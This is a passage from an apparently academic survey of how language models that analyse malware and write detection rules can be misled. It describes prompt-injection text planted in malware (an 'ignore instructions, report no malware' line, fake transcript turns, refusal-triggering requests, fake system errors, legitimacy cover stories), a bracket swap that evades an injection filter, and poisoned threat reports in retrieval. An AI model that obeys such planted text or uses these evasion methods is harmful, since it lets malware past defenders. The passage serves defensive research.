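Newsome and colleagues evaluated this attack by calculation and found that a wide range of realistic values satisfies its conditions. Perdisci and colleagues exploited the same assumption of independence by putting fragments of "shockwave-flash" in their fake flows, and their experiments show that the assumption fails in practice. Newsome and colleagues also describe a version for spam filters, in which a spammer could add phrases typical of a job offer so that a filter trained on the spam might block a real offer.

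Rules that count strings can lead to the same dilemma. In the earlier example of a YARA rule with eight strings, suppose the malware's author copied the five decoys from an ordinary installer. A rule that requires three matches or fewer flags the installer, and one that requires more misses the malware once the author drops the decoys. To avoid both errors, the rule writer would have to recognise the installer's strings and leave them out.

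### Doctored files and antivirus companies

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two unnamed former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had accused it of using such a method against its competitors. They said the company added suspicious code to copies of legitimate files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal so that rival products would flag the original files. Kaspersky Lab denied ever running such a campaign and said that an unknown party had caused false alarms in its own products in the same way.

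Someone did submit doctored files. Microsoft's head of antimalware research told Reuters that in March 2013 the company's software had quarantined harmless printer code on customers' computers. His team found that someone had put malicious code into a copy of the legitimate printer file. They later found thousands of other good files altered to look bad. He did not name a culprit, and no public investigation is known to have confirmed the accusation against Kaspersky Lab.

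Kaspersky Lab publicly demonstrated a related weakness in 2010. It marked ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, and within about ten days as many as 14 other companies flagged them too. This showed that a false label can spread when companies rely on one another's verdicts. A language model that writes rules using malicious samples from the same services would receive the same false labels.

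### False alarms in Trident

*Trident* gives detailed figures on false alarms from rules written by a language model. It used sandbox reports, which list what a program did when it ran, such as the files it created and the settings it changed. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, first judged 1,000 reports directly. It recognised 96.2% of the malware but also called 8.8% of the benign programs malicious.

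One of those benign programs had a valid digital signature, and no scanner on VirusTotal flagged it. The model classified the program as malware partly because it changed internet proxy settings. When the designers had the model write a rule for this behavior, the rule matched 158 of 7,006 benign programs, or 2.3%. The model could not learn from a single report that changing proxy settings, though unusual, is often harmless.

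The designers then had the model write rules from 4,307 malware samples, about three for each sample. They kept a rule only if it met five conditions:

- It had valid syntax.
- It matched the sample from which the model wrote it.
- It matched none of the 7,006 benign programs.
- It caused errors on fewer than 10% of files.
- It finished running within five minutes.

Of the 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed. Many tested for the same behaviour, so the designers grouped rules with similar names. This produced 2,396 groups, most containing a single rule. If no rule matches a program, the system labels it benign. If rules from more than six groups match, it labels the program malicious. Otherwise, the model classifies the program from its report. The complete Trident system combines the results from the rules and the model with that of a conventional classifier, which examines the file without running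 it.

All the malware and benign programs for writing and filtering rules came from the first month of the dataset, September 2019, which also included older files. The designers chose settings using the second month and tested on later programs, up to September 2020. The average results were:

| Method | Malware detected | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with the model deciding uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
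| Conventional classifier alone | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Complete Trident system | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The first row shows how much a benign test can miss. None of the 8,648 rules had matched any of the 7,006 benign programs in the test, but together they flagged 1.6% of later benign programs, or about one in 60. A rule that matches one benign program in 10,000 has a 50% chance of matching none of 7,006, so many such rules can pass when thousands are tested. Benign software also changes over the months. Chung and Mok exploited these same two weaknesses, which here caused false alarms without any attacker.

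Measuring the combined false alarms of all the rules can reveal the problem only if the benign files played no part in selecting the rules. Measuring them on the original collection would not have revealed it, because the total there was zero by design.

Some errors came from the limits of the rule language. The model often tried to detect randomly generated file names, but the language could only describe their form, such as five to ten lower-case letters followed by ".exe" or ".dll". Ordinary names like "olepro" also fit that description.

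Trident's designers repeated the experiment with malware from 2026 to check that the model had not just memorised the older samples. The new rules detected 93.9% of the test malware. But they had no new benign programs and filtered the rules with the old ones, so this test doesn't show how often the rules would flag current benign software.

None of the tests included malware built to cause false alarms. An attacker could make malware imitate a chosen benign program's behaviour, for example by creating the same files and settings. Requiring matches from more than six groups makes this harder, but malware can imitate many behaviours at once. The groups also depend on the names the model gives its rules, so two differently named rules for the same behaviour might count as two groups.

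### Rare but important programs

A language model's general knowledge may prevent some of these mistakes. In one older set of sandbox reports, the word "Spotify" appeared only in reports on malware. Trident's designers expect that a language model, unlike a conventional classifier, would not treat the word as a sign of malware, because it can identify Spotify as a music service. This protection is probably weakest for obscure software, which is also the most likely to be missing from the benign collection.

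Suppose that a program for controlling hospital laboratory equipment makes up one in 100,000 benign files. An attacker copies some of its distinctive strings into malware, and a language model writes a rule that requires them. The defender tests the rule on 50,000 randomly chosen benign files. The chance that the test includes the laboratory program is

```
1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%
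```

The test therefore has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong. A collection the size of Trident's would include the program only about 7% of the time, and the defender would need about 300,000 files for a 95% chance of including it.

An attacker can also try several programs. If ten were each this rare, a random set of 50,000 files would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of including all ten.

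The rule may pass even if the test includes the laboratory program. A limit of 0.01% allows five false alarms in 50,000 files, and this program would probably cause only one. Every false alarm counts equally toward the limit, whether the file belongs to a game or to a machine that a hospital needs every day.

The collections of benign software used to test detection rules are not random samples. Even a large public collection may omit software that a hospital or factory wrote for its own use, so the organisation would have to add that software to the test itself. Otherwise, it may not learn that a rule wrongly matches the software until the rule is in use. If the rule only raises an alert, staff can still correct it before it blocks the software.

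## Text in malware aimed at the model that analyses it

A signature generator such as Polygraph would treat an English sentence inside a worm like any other run of bytes. The sentence could become a decoy, but its meaning would have no effect. A language model also interprets the sentence, so the meaning can change how the model analyses the rest of the file.

Text in malware can manipulate the model that analyses it in three ways. The model may follow an instruction in the file, which is the usual meaning of prompt injection. It may refuse to continue. Or it may complete the analysis but accept a false claim that the file is legitimate. Researchers have tested instructions and false claims on several models, and malware authors have tried instructions and text meant to trigger a refusal. The experiments below measured a model's verdict on a file, its description of what the file does, or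 the next step it proposed, but none had a model write a detection rule.

### Instructions in the file

In June 2025 someone anonymously uploaded an unfinished piece of Windows malware named Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained a sentence telling any AI model to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the sentence didn't work on either OpenAI model its researchers tried, o3 or GPT-4.1. The researchers could only guess why the malware's author included it.

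A blunt command like this is easy to recognise. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026) describes an attack using text that is harder to tell apart from the model's own work. The target was an agent that analyses programs with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into readable source code. The model's input is a running transcript of its own messages and Ghidra's results. The planted text imitates a continuation of that transcript, in which the model finds an error, repeats the analysis and receives the code of a different program. An algorithm varied the wording until Qwen3-8B, a small open model, described the wrong program.

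The test used four short, harmless programs. The agent described a program that prints a greeting as one that lists Fibonacci numbers, and a program that creates a file as one that adds two numbers. The same four files also misled a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, although nobody had adapted the wording for that model. It found the real greeting among the strings the program prints but ignored it in its conclusion.

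Real malware would be harder to disguise this way. Ghidra cuts off strings longer than 2,048 characters, which limits how complicated the false program can be. Anyone looking at the code would also notice a long block of text with no obvious purpose.

### Filters for planted text

Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, repeated the attack on 20 programs and tested whether a filter could catch the text before the model read it. Without a filter, the attack succeeded against Qwen3-8B on all 20 programs and against GPT-OSS-120B on 65% of them.

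Their simplest filter searched for the markers that separate turns in a model's transcript. They defeated it by replacing one kind of bracket with another. The filter then flagged none of the 20 files, and the altered text still misled Qwen3-8B on eight and GPT-OSS-120B on ten.

They also trained a classifier, built on a small language model, to recognise planted text in two kinds of output: the list of strings in a file, and the decompiled source code of its functions. Four of the programs had planted text in two functions, so there were 24 functions to check:

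| Output that the classifier checked | Original text flagged | Text with new brackets flagged | Attack adapted to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of strings | 20 of 20 files | 20 of 20 files | Succeeded on 20 of 20 programs |
| Decompiled functions | 15 of 24 functions | 17 of 24 functions | Succeeded on 13 of 20 programs |

In the last column, an attack counts as a success only if the text passed the classifier and misled the model. Some text can appear in the decompiled code but not in the list of strings, and such text never reaches a classifier that checks only the list. The successes against that classifier probably relied on this, because Crawford and McClure say elsewhere in the paper that their search found no text that passed while visible in the list.

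The perfect score on lists of strings therefore holds only for attackers who haven't prepared for the classifier. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The scores on the separate test set are consistent with a sample of 41 texts, of which five were malicious and one was harmless but flagged. That is too few texts to show how often the filter would interrupt the analysis of harmless files.

### Effects of presentation

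Newer models also follow planted text in some conditions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, built RARE-Bench, a benchmark of synthetic, harmless programs. Each program has a clean version and a version with planted content, and both pass the same behaviour checks, so a difference in the model's analysis can't come from how the programs behaved in those checks.

In one study, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each analysed 20 programs, giving 40 cases. When the file's content was mixed in with the rest of the prompt, in 35 cases the models proposed an unsafe action requested in the planted text. They never proposed it for the clean versions. When the prompt explicitly presented the same content as data, they still proposed the action in 15 cases. All 15 were blocked by a separate program that checks each request against what the analyst has authorised.

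A later study used 16 other programs and real output from analysis tools. The planted text reached the same two models in all 32 sessions, but neither proposed the action. Both the programs and the prompt format had changed, so the comparison doesn't show what made the difference.

Santos-Grueiro had also run an exploratory study of 11,520 calls to four models, covering several kinds of planted content. With the least protected prompt, the models accepted the planted claim or instruction 3.9 percentage points more often than for clean programs. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 9.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. The result of 35 out of 40 is evidence that current models can be very susceptible, but it isn't a typical rate for all prompts and files.

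### One string reported by several tools

Planted text can also mislead an analysis without giving the model any instructions. Suppose a harmless program contains an unused string that names a way of stealing passwords. One tool lists the string, another shows it in the decompiled code, and a third includes it in a summary. A model may cite all three as evidence that the program steals passwords, although they all come from the same string.

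Santos-Grueiro tested this with a checker that accepted a claim in a model's draft report if the draft cited enough evidence of the right kind. In the study of 20 programs, the checker accepted 23 of 40 false claims. When a draft combined the output of three real tools, it accepted all 32, compared with 6 of 32 for clean versions of the programs. It accepted none of the 48 false claims in drafts based on a single tool.

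He then had the program count all evidence from the same origin as one piece. The program rejected all these planted claims and still accepted all the true claims in the control cases. This method requires a reliable record of where each piece of evidence came from, and a system loses that record if it passes the model plain text.

Polygraph's Bayes rules made a similar mistake with the fragments of "shockwave-flash". A language model that counts one string several times might write a rule for something the malware only mentions.

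### Refusals and interrupted analyses

Language models refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and an attacker can put such a request in a file. Researchers at the security company ESET found an example in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads a program that installs further malware. It also contains a request for guidance on nuclear weapons, written as a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET did not report testing whether any scanner did so.

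Malicious software packages have carried similar text. According to ESET and SentinelLABS (the research team of the security company SentinelOne), the company Socket found that some PyPI packages in the 2026 Hades campaign opened with false system instructions and content meant to trigger a model's safety policy, followed by the malicious JavaScript. ESET adds that the company StepSecurity found a prompt in the same broader campaign with instructions for models to ignore the malicious code and call the package clean.

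These accounts show what the attackers tried, but none reports that the text got a package past a model. Other defences caught at least part of the campaign quickly. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) says that the company quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of their publication on 8 June. It calls their use of a JavaScript runtime an immediate warning sign in Python tools. StepSecurity counted at least 29 affected packages in the campaign's second wave, according to SecurityWeek.

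An attacker can also try to fill the model's prompt. ESET describes a JavaScript package whose main file repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. If a system passes only the beginning of such a file to the model, the model doesn't receive the code that a rule should match.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes the most elaborate known attempt to stop an analysis. It attributes the Mac malware involved, with high confidence, to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The malware steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control of the computer. It also contains 38 false system messages about expired credentials, insufficient memory, a full disk and repeated failures. The messages imitate the format an analysis system might use to separate its instructions from the contents of a sample. A model that treated them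 as real might abandon the analysis because its own session appeared to have failed.

SentinelLABS inferred this purpose from the text and doesn't report trying it on a model. Gaslight is therefore an observed attempt, like GuardBreaker.

A refusal is easier to notice than a false description because the system receives no analysis, and it can then pass the file to a person or another model. But if the system treats a missing answer as a sign that the file is harmless, or goes on to the next sample, the attacker has stopped a detection rule from being written.

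### False signs of legitimacy

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to 50 malicious Windows programs, in a part of each file that the computer doesn't execute. The text presented the program as part of a real security product and explained its suspicious functions as normal for such software. The researchers also adjusted details such as the version and date to fit the story, but left the instructions that the malware executes unchanged.

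An ordinary program then extracted each file's metadata, strings and list of imported system functions. From this extract, a language model judged the file benign, suspicious or malicious, or declined to decide. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already in use in mid-2025, had called 35 of the 50 original files malicious. Choi and colleagues used those 35 to compare three models, and added a test on 40 malicious Linux programs with a version of the story adapted to Linux:

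| Model | Windows files judged benign | Windows files with any verdict other than malicious | Linux files judged benign | Linux files with any verdict other than malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The results for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on Windows files probably overstate the effect of the planted text. Choi and colleagues selected the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may not have originally called all of them malicious. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files as suspicious both before and after the change. If those nine are among the 25 in the table, the planted text lowered its verdict on at most 16 files.

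Gemini's errors came from the story rather than from following commands. When Choi and colleagues planted direct commands to the model instead, none of the 35 verdicts changed to benign. How well the story fit the malware also mattered. A vague claim that the file was an academic sample changed 40% of the verdicts to benign, and a claim that it was an authorised security test changed 51%. The claim that it was a security product testing itself changed 83%, even without the matching version and date. A security product might plausibly record keystrokes and take screenshots, as much of the Windows malware did. The claim fits many of the Linux samples less well, because they resembled malware for taking over household devices.

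A warning in the prompt helped but didn't solve the problem. Choi and colleagues told Gemini that the attacker controls the strings and metadata, and that it should verify any claims about a file that appear in the file itself. Gemini then judged 15 of the 35 files benign, down from 29.

An unconvincing cover story can backfire. In small preliminary tests, contradictions between the planted text and the rest of the file led the model to conclude that the file was posing as something else. When Claude Opus 4.7 still judged a file malicious, it often treated the story itself as suspicious, since legitimate products rarely contain explanations addressed to reverse engineers.

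### Conventional rules on the same files

Planted text has no such influence on a program that only compares bytes. The *Skynet* entry in the malware catalogue Malpedia includes a YARA rule that the signature generator yara-signator produced in September 2026. The rule matches files that contain at least seven of its ten machine-code patterns. None of these patterns is the sentence addressed to AI models. The malware's author could reword or delete that sentence without affecting the rule, but would have to change at least four of the patterns to evade it.

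Apple's built-in malware scanner detected Gaslight before SentinelLABS published its report. It matched the file's hash, so a copy with any change would evade it. The scanners on VirusTotal that examine files without running them still missed the sample when the report came out. By the time Moonlock published *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*, 29 security vendors detected a sample. The false messages evidently didn't stop those vendors, though the count doesn't show whether they used language models or conventional rules.

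Adding text can still break a conventional rule by changing the file. In the ALIBI experiment, Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs, but it missed ten of those 39 after they were modified. Choi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the file's structure and metadata, not to the meaning of the text. They also enlarged the files to match the size of the real product. A rule that applies only to files under 500 kilobytes, like the one for the invented downloader, would miss a file enlarged beyond that limit. Patterns of machine code should still match, because the code is unchanged.

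The planted text can help defenders find the malware. Few ordinary programs contain dozens of false error messages for an AI system, so a rule for Gaslight could search for them. But the malware works without the messages, so the attacker could easily remove them. Separate rules for the messages and the malicious code would therefore be safer. To evade the rule for the messages, the attacker would have to rewrite them or give up the attack on the model, and the rule for the code would still apply.

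### From a wrong analysis to a wrong rule

The share of verdicts that an attacker can change may differ from the share of rules that will miss the malware, depending on what the system does with the model's analysis.

If a model's verdict decides which samples get a rule, malware wrongly judged benign gets none. Gemini's 30 wrong verdicts would then leave 30 samples without rules, although rules written for related malware might still catch some of them. A suspicious verdict does less harm if the system also writes rules for suspicious files.

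RuleLLM and LLMDYara start from samples already identified as malware, so a changed verdict would not directly affect them. However, their models still select which features are important. A model that accepted the ALIBI story might treat keystroke recording as normal and leave it out of the rule, even with the file already labelled malicious. It is not known whether this happens, because the ALIBI experiment collected only verdicts, confidence levels and short explanations.

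A false description of the program could lead the model to write a rule for code that the malware doesn't execute. Running the rule on the original sample would catch only some of these errors. In the attack by Crawford and colleagues, the file contains the false program's code as text, so a rule that searched for a string from that text would pass the test, like a rule based on any other decoy. The test would catch a rule that searched for the false program's machine code, because the file doesn't contain it.

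Even a model that recognises the deception could write a harmful rule. The text in the ALIBI experiment includes names and server addresses from a real security product. If the model treated them as signs of the malware, its rule might also flag the genuine product. Text meant to make malware look legitimate would then work as an allergy attack against security software, unless the defender's benign collection included that product.

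## Misleading public threat reports

An attacker can also mislead a model that writes rules without changing the malware. Anyone can publish a threat report, and systems such as LLMCloudHunter write rules from such reports. A false report can affect every organisation that collects it, whereas text hidden in malware affects only a model that reads that sample. The attacker also does not need to hide instructions in the report, because the system already treats reports as a source of facts.

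### From a published report to a rule

A false report can reach a rule in four steps:

1. The attacker publishes it, for example as a blog post, a social media message or an entry in a free feed of threat data.
2. The defender's software collects it and stores it in a library, usually as short passages.
3. When the model needs information, the software searches the library for passages that resemble the question.
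4. The model drafts a rule from the passages it receives.

The search in step 3 often converts the question and each passage into numerical vectors. It then calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The model receives the passages most similar to the question, whether or not they are true. An attacker can therefore influence what the model reads about a domain just by publishing a post about it. If the domain is new, there are no genuine reports for the search to find instead.

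If a report falsely describes the attacker's infrastructure as harmless, the rule writer may leave that infrastructure out of a new rule or add an exception for it to an existing one. Either leads to a missed detection, and an exception can also disable a rule that was working.

A report may instead list harmless infrastructure as malicious, which leads to false alarms. If the software blocks whatever it flags, the report works as an allergy attack. The damage could be large if the report lists a server that delivers content for thousands of websites.

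A report can also describe the wrong technique, such as a scheduled task when the malware actually restarts itself through a Windows registry entry. A rule that looks for the scheduled task would miss the malware, and it would also cause false alarms if legitimate programs create similar tasks.

A test on benign data can reveal that a rule flags a popular service, and a test on logs of the attack can reveal that a rule looks for the wrong technique. An error is harder to find when a report leads the model not to write a rule for a domain, because there is no rule to test.

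### A blog post that clears an attacker's domain

In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) tested a false report of this last kind. In their scenario, an attacker has set up a domain whose name suggests Windows security updates, for use in a future malware campaign. Before the campaign, the attacker publishes a blog post attributed to the security chief of an invented company.

The post says that several detection products recently flagged the domain, but that the company investigated and found it harmless. It claims that a browser extension uses the domain to check for updates, and supports this with technical details, including captured traffic, security certificates, and internet addresses belonging to Akamai, a large content-delivery company. It also says that none of 98 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the domain. It advises readers to suppress alerts for the domain and create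 exceptions for the extension.

Some of this evidence could be true. A domain that nobody has used in an attack would probably have a clean record on VirusTotal, so an attacker could cite that record accurately. The post also gives analysts a reason to dismiss any alerts that the campaign later causes.

This invented Sigma rule shows what could happen if a rule writer followed the advice:

```
detection:
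    selection:
        Initiated: 'true'
        Image|contains: '\AppData\Local\Temp\'
    filter_updates:
        DestinationHostname: 'winsecure-updates.example'
    condition: selection and not filter_updates
```

The rule flags any program that runs from a temporary folder and connects to the internet, unless it connects to the listed domain. Without that exception, the rule could have caught malware running from the folder even if the defender had never heard of the domain.

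Jia and colleagues asked a model whether the domain had any connection with known attackers or malware, rather than having it write a rule. One false post was enough to make the model answer that the domain was benign. The post was the best match for the question, with a similarity of 0.84.

### Scoring the source

Jia and colleagues propose a defence, AuthRank, that judges a document by the support it has from other documents. They argue that checking the content itself is difficult because there may be nothing to confirm information about a new threat, and attackers can imitate the style of genuine reports.

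The program starts by building a citation graph, in which links between documents represent support. Threat reports rarely contain explicit citations, and a report may cite another only to refute it, so in the experiments Gemma 2-27B, an open language model from Google, inferred the links. For each pair of documents with a similarity above 0.5, it rated from 0 to 1 how far the later document continued or built on the earlier one. This rating is the weight of the link from the later document to the earlier one.

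The program then applies PageRank, the method Chung and Mok adapted to estimate how many visits to a website would reach a blocked page. For a library of *n* documents, the authority of document *i* is

```
A(i) = 0.15 / n + 0.85 · Σ over documents j that link to i  [ A(j) · w(j,i) / W(j) ]
```

Here w(*j*,*i*) is the weight of the link from *j* to *i*, and W(*j*) is the total weight of the links from *j*. A document gains the most authority from documents that have high authority and link to little else.

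Once a document passes a chosen age, the program lowers its authority each month by 1% of the original value, so half remains after another 50 months. The program then adds the average authority of the author's earlier documents and rescales the totals so that the lowest score in the library is 0 and the highest is 1.

To answer a question, the software finds twice as many similar passages as it needs, then keeps the half with the highest AuthRank scores. Searching by similarity first prevents a respected but irrelevant report from displacing a relevant one. The model also receives the scores, with instructions to take them into account.

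The false blog post scored only 0.05. With AuthRank, the top passage came from a genuine document with a similarity of 0.68 and a score of 0.21. The model then answered that it didn't know whether the domain was linked to malware, which would give a rule writer no reason to add an exception or to write a rule for the domain.

In five further tests, Jia and colleagues asked about well-known hacking groups after adding ten false passages for each question:

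| Question | False answer in the planted passages | Score of best genuine source | Score of best false passage | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Cozy Bear linked to? | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct (Russia) |
| What kind of organisation is Fancy Bear? | An independent company | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct (state-sponsored) |
| What does Lazarus Group attack? | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct (finance and cryptocurrency) |
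| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct (a criminal group) |

The model declined to answer when the search returned only false passages. The four correct answers are weaker evidence for the defence, because Jia and colleagues don't report what the model answered without the scores. Its training data may have already identified Cozy Bear as Russian. The invented domain is a better test because it could not have been in the training data.

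On MS MARCO, a general collection of questions and documents, AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases when each question had one to five false documents. MS MARCO doesn't list authors or dates, so the improvement came from the citation graph alone.

### Low scores for genuine new reports

The library of threat information contained only about 300 excerpts, and Jia and colleagues describe these tests as illustrative. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scores. An attacker who did could publish follow-up posts to support the false one. Suppose ten follow-ups link only to the original post and nothing links to them. Each has an authority of 0.15/*n*, so the original rises from 0.15/*n* to

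```
(0.15 / n) · (1 + 0.85 · 10) = 9.5 · (0.15 / n)
```

The attacker could also impersonate a respected author, or first build a reputation with accurate reports. Mixing true statements into a false report might also help. Jia and colleagues found that the model sometimes linked false documents to genuine ones because the false documents contained correct facts. A false report published early could therefore gain authority from the genuine reports that followed.

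The scores of false and genuine documents overlapped in the tests. In the test of the invented domain, the genuine document that ranked first scored 0.21, lower than the highest-scoring false passage in each of the other five tests. If the scores are comparable across tests, no fixed minimum score would have separated false documents from genuine ones.

New reports are a harder problem. Only a later document can link to an earlier one, so the newest report in the library never has any support, whether or not it is true. The author's record can raise its score, but a researcher whose work isn't yet in the library has no record. A genuine warning from an unknown researcher would look much like the invented blog post. Jia and colleagues acknowledged this drawback but did not measure how often AuthRank would suppress genuine new reports.

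This matters most for new attacks. A defender who ignores one report on a familiar attack can probably find others, and a rule may already exist. For a new attack, the first report may be the only one, and the attack can spread while the defender waits for confirmation. Informal sources can report threats very early. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites research that found Twitter posts relevant to a vulnerability up to 148 days before it appeared in the US national vulnerability database.

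Requiring different levels of authority for different actions could reduce the drawback. A report from an unknown author could justify a rule that only raises an alert, where a false claim wastes some of an analyst's time. An exception or a rule that blocks traffic could require better support. Under this policy, the false blog post could not have suppressed any alerts, but a genuine first warning could still have led to a rule.

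### Recognising false reports from their text

Many systems that collect threat information begin with a filter that discards text unrelated to security. Shafee and colleagues tested whether such filters would accept irrelevant messages that sound like security warnings. They used a public set of 31,281 tweets, of which 11,074 were about security. For each security tweet, a program identified the three words that contributed most to the tweet's classification. ChatGPT-4o then kept those words and changed others so that the tweet was no longer about security.

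One example is a message announcing a "Remote Configuration Expansion" module for a real software product. The module's initials, RCE, normally stand for remote code execution, a serious kind of vulnerability. The message also contains a number formatted like a vulnerability identifier and a "performance rating" of 10/10.

Three security professionals removed 1,340 messages that didn't resemble security text. A specialised classifier accepted 97% of the remaining 9,734 as security-related, and ChatGPT-4o accepted 75%. The difference may be partly because Shafee and colleagues had revised the prompt until more than 80% of the results fooled the specialised classifier.

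These figures don't measure how well false threat reports work. The filter checks whether a message is about security, not whether it is true. A false accusation against a harmless server is about security, so even a perfect filter of this kind would let it through. A message about an imaginary configuration module may get past the filter, but it contains little that a model could turn into a rule.

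Shafee and colleagues also tested messages closer to false reports. They swapped the names of products, organisations, versions and types of attack between real tweets, producing 23,547 messages that could attribute a vulnerability to the wrong product. The classifier accepted 82% of these and 88% of 110,740 paraphrases of real warnings. An attacker could use such messages to bury genuine warnings or make a single claim seem to have many sources.

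False messages did more lasting damage when they entered the classifier's training data. Shafee and colleagues labelled the 9,402 accepted fakes as security-related and added them over seven rounds of retraining. Recall fell from 93% after the first round to 49% after the last, so the final classifier missed about half of the genuine security tweets. The decline was small until they had added 4,500 fakes. An attacker would therefore need to get many messages past the analysts who approve new training data. A language model that reads reports without being retrained on them would not degrade in this way.

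People are also poor at recognising invented threat reports. In an earlier experiment described in The Conversation, false descriptions written by a language model fooled professional threat hunters. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on security texts. People could not tell its reports from genuine ones, whether or not they had a background in computer science. Huang and colleagues also tested automatic detectors to provide a baseline for later work.

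In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) obtained a similar result with a very small model that they trained on a personal computer. Security professionals judged about 50% of the reports correctly, no better than guessing. The researchers also trained a detector for the task, which reached 98.5% accuracy on its test set and 88.5% on unfamiliar data.

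Because most reports are genuine, a detector with even the lower accuracy can flag more genuine reports than fakes. If 10 out of 1,000 reports were fake and the detector were right 88.5% of the time for both kinds, it would flag about nine fakes and 114 genuine reports. Discarding everything flagged would remove more than 12 genuine reports for each fake.

A more basic problem is that such detectors look for signs of machine-written text, which don't show whether a report is accurate. A security company may use a language model to write up a real attack, and an attacker can write a false report by hand. An attacker could also copy a genuine human-written report and change one address. Nearly all of the text would still be accurate, but a rule based on that address would be wrong.

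### Errors with honest reports

Models also make mistakes on reports that aren't meant to mislead. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 real reports with an average length of 3,009 words. The models had to extract the attacking group's name, the campaign's start date, the vulnerabilities and the attack method. Precision was 0.76, so about a quarter of the extracted items were wrong. Earlier studies had reported 0.83 to 0.89 for single sentences and short paragraphs.

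Longer reports are harder partly because they contain more true but irrelevant information. A report on one campaign may mention other groups that used the same method, or other methods that the same group used before. The models also gave different answers when asked the same question again. They were overconfident too, so a system can't rely on their stated confidence to filter out errors. Adding examples to the prompt or fine-tuning the models helped only partly.

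*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang et al., 2025) sorted models' errors by cause. Conflicting reports contributed to failures in 25.4% of cases for general-purpose models and 18.8% for models specialised in security. Attackers' deliberate reuse of known indicators contributed in 2.8% of cases for general-purpose models and 0.9% for specialised ones. An attacker's false report may therefore cause an error just by contradicting genuine reports, even if the model does not treat it as true.

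In the same study, some models appeared to judge sources fairly well. On a test of source reliability, GPT-5 scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but two security models scored only about 0.54. GPT-5 was also the best of 15 models at recognising false flags, evidence planted to implicate someone else, although its F1 score was only 0.68. For YARA rules, Meng and colleagues measured how closely the wording matched a reference rule, and the best model scored 0.48 out of 1. This score doesn't measure detection, because two rules with different wording can match the same files.

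Newer models still make such errors. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on raw evidence from 49 malware samples and five recreated attack campaigns. The models separated malicious indicators from benign activity better than fixed rules, but they found only a fraction of the indicators and often struggled to tie their claims to the evidence. A company that uses a model to draft its threat reports could therefore publish incomplete ones without meaning to mislead anyone.

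A fair test of a false report would compare it with an accurate version of the same report, using the same model. If the model got 24% of details wrong with the accurate version and 30% with the false one, the manipulation would account for only six percentage points. Jia and colleagues instead compared results with and without their defence, which measures the effect of the defence.

Average error rates can also understate how serious manipulation is, because an attacker chooses the claim that protects a particular campaign, while honest errors can affect any report.

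### Exploit code that didn't work

On 3 December 2025, the public learned of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software called React Server Components that lets an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Within hours, people began publishing what they presented as exploits for it. According to Datadog Security Labs, the first of these did not work, and some of the early code was visibly AI-generated. Baines, who works for VulnCheck, a company that reviews public exploit code, calls the first wave almost entirely useless in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*.

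Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirms that a working exploit was public by 4:30 p.m. Eastern time the next day. More poor code followed, and by noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits from GitHub and rejected 127. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* also describes a flood of fake exploits and scanners.

The official fix caused confusion too. According to Miggo, the developers combined it with many unrelated changes in a patch of about 700 lines. Researchers who studied the patch to find the flaw investigated unrelated code and published incorrect analyses.

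Baines does not suggest that anyone published the useless code to deceive defenders, and he gives no example of a detection rule that failed because of it. The case shows that false technical material can spread quickly even when nobody intends to deceive. The files that Microsoft found in 2013 were doctored deliberately, but they were samples, not reports.

A rule based on the first public exploit could easily have failed. The exploit put its commands in two particular parameters of a web request, so a rule that looked for commands there would have matched the published code but missed any working attack that placed them elsewhere. Running the exploit against a vulnerable test server would have shown that it didn't work. Like TaintCheck, this test doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

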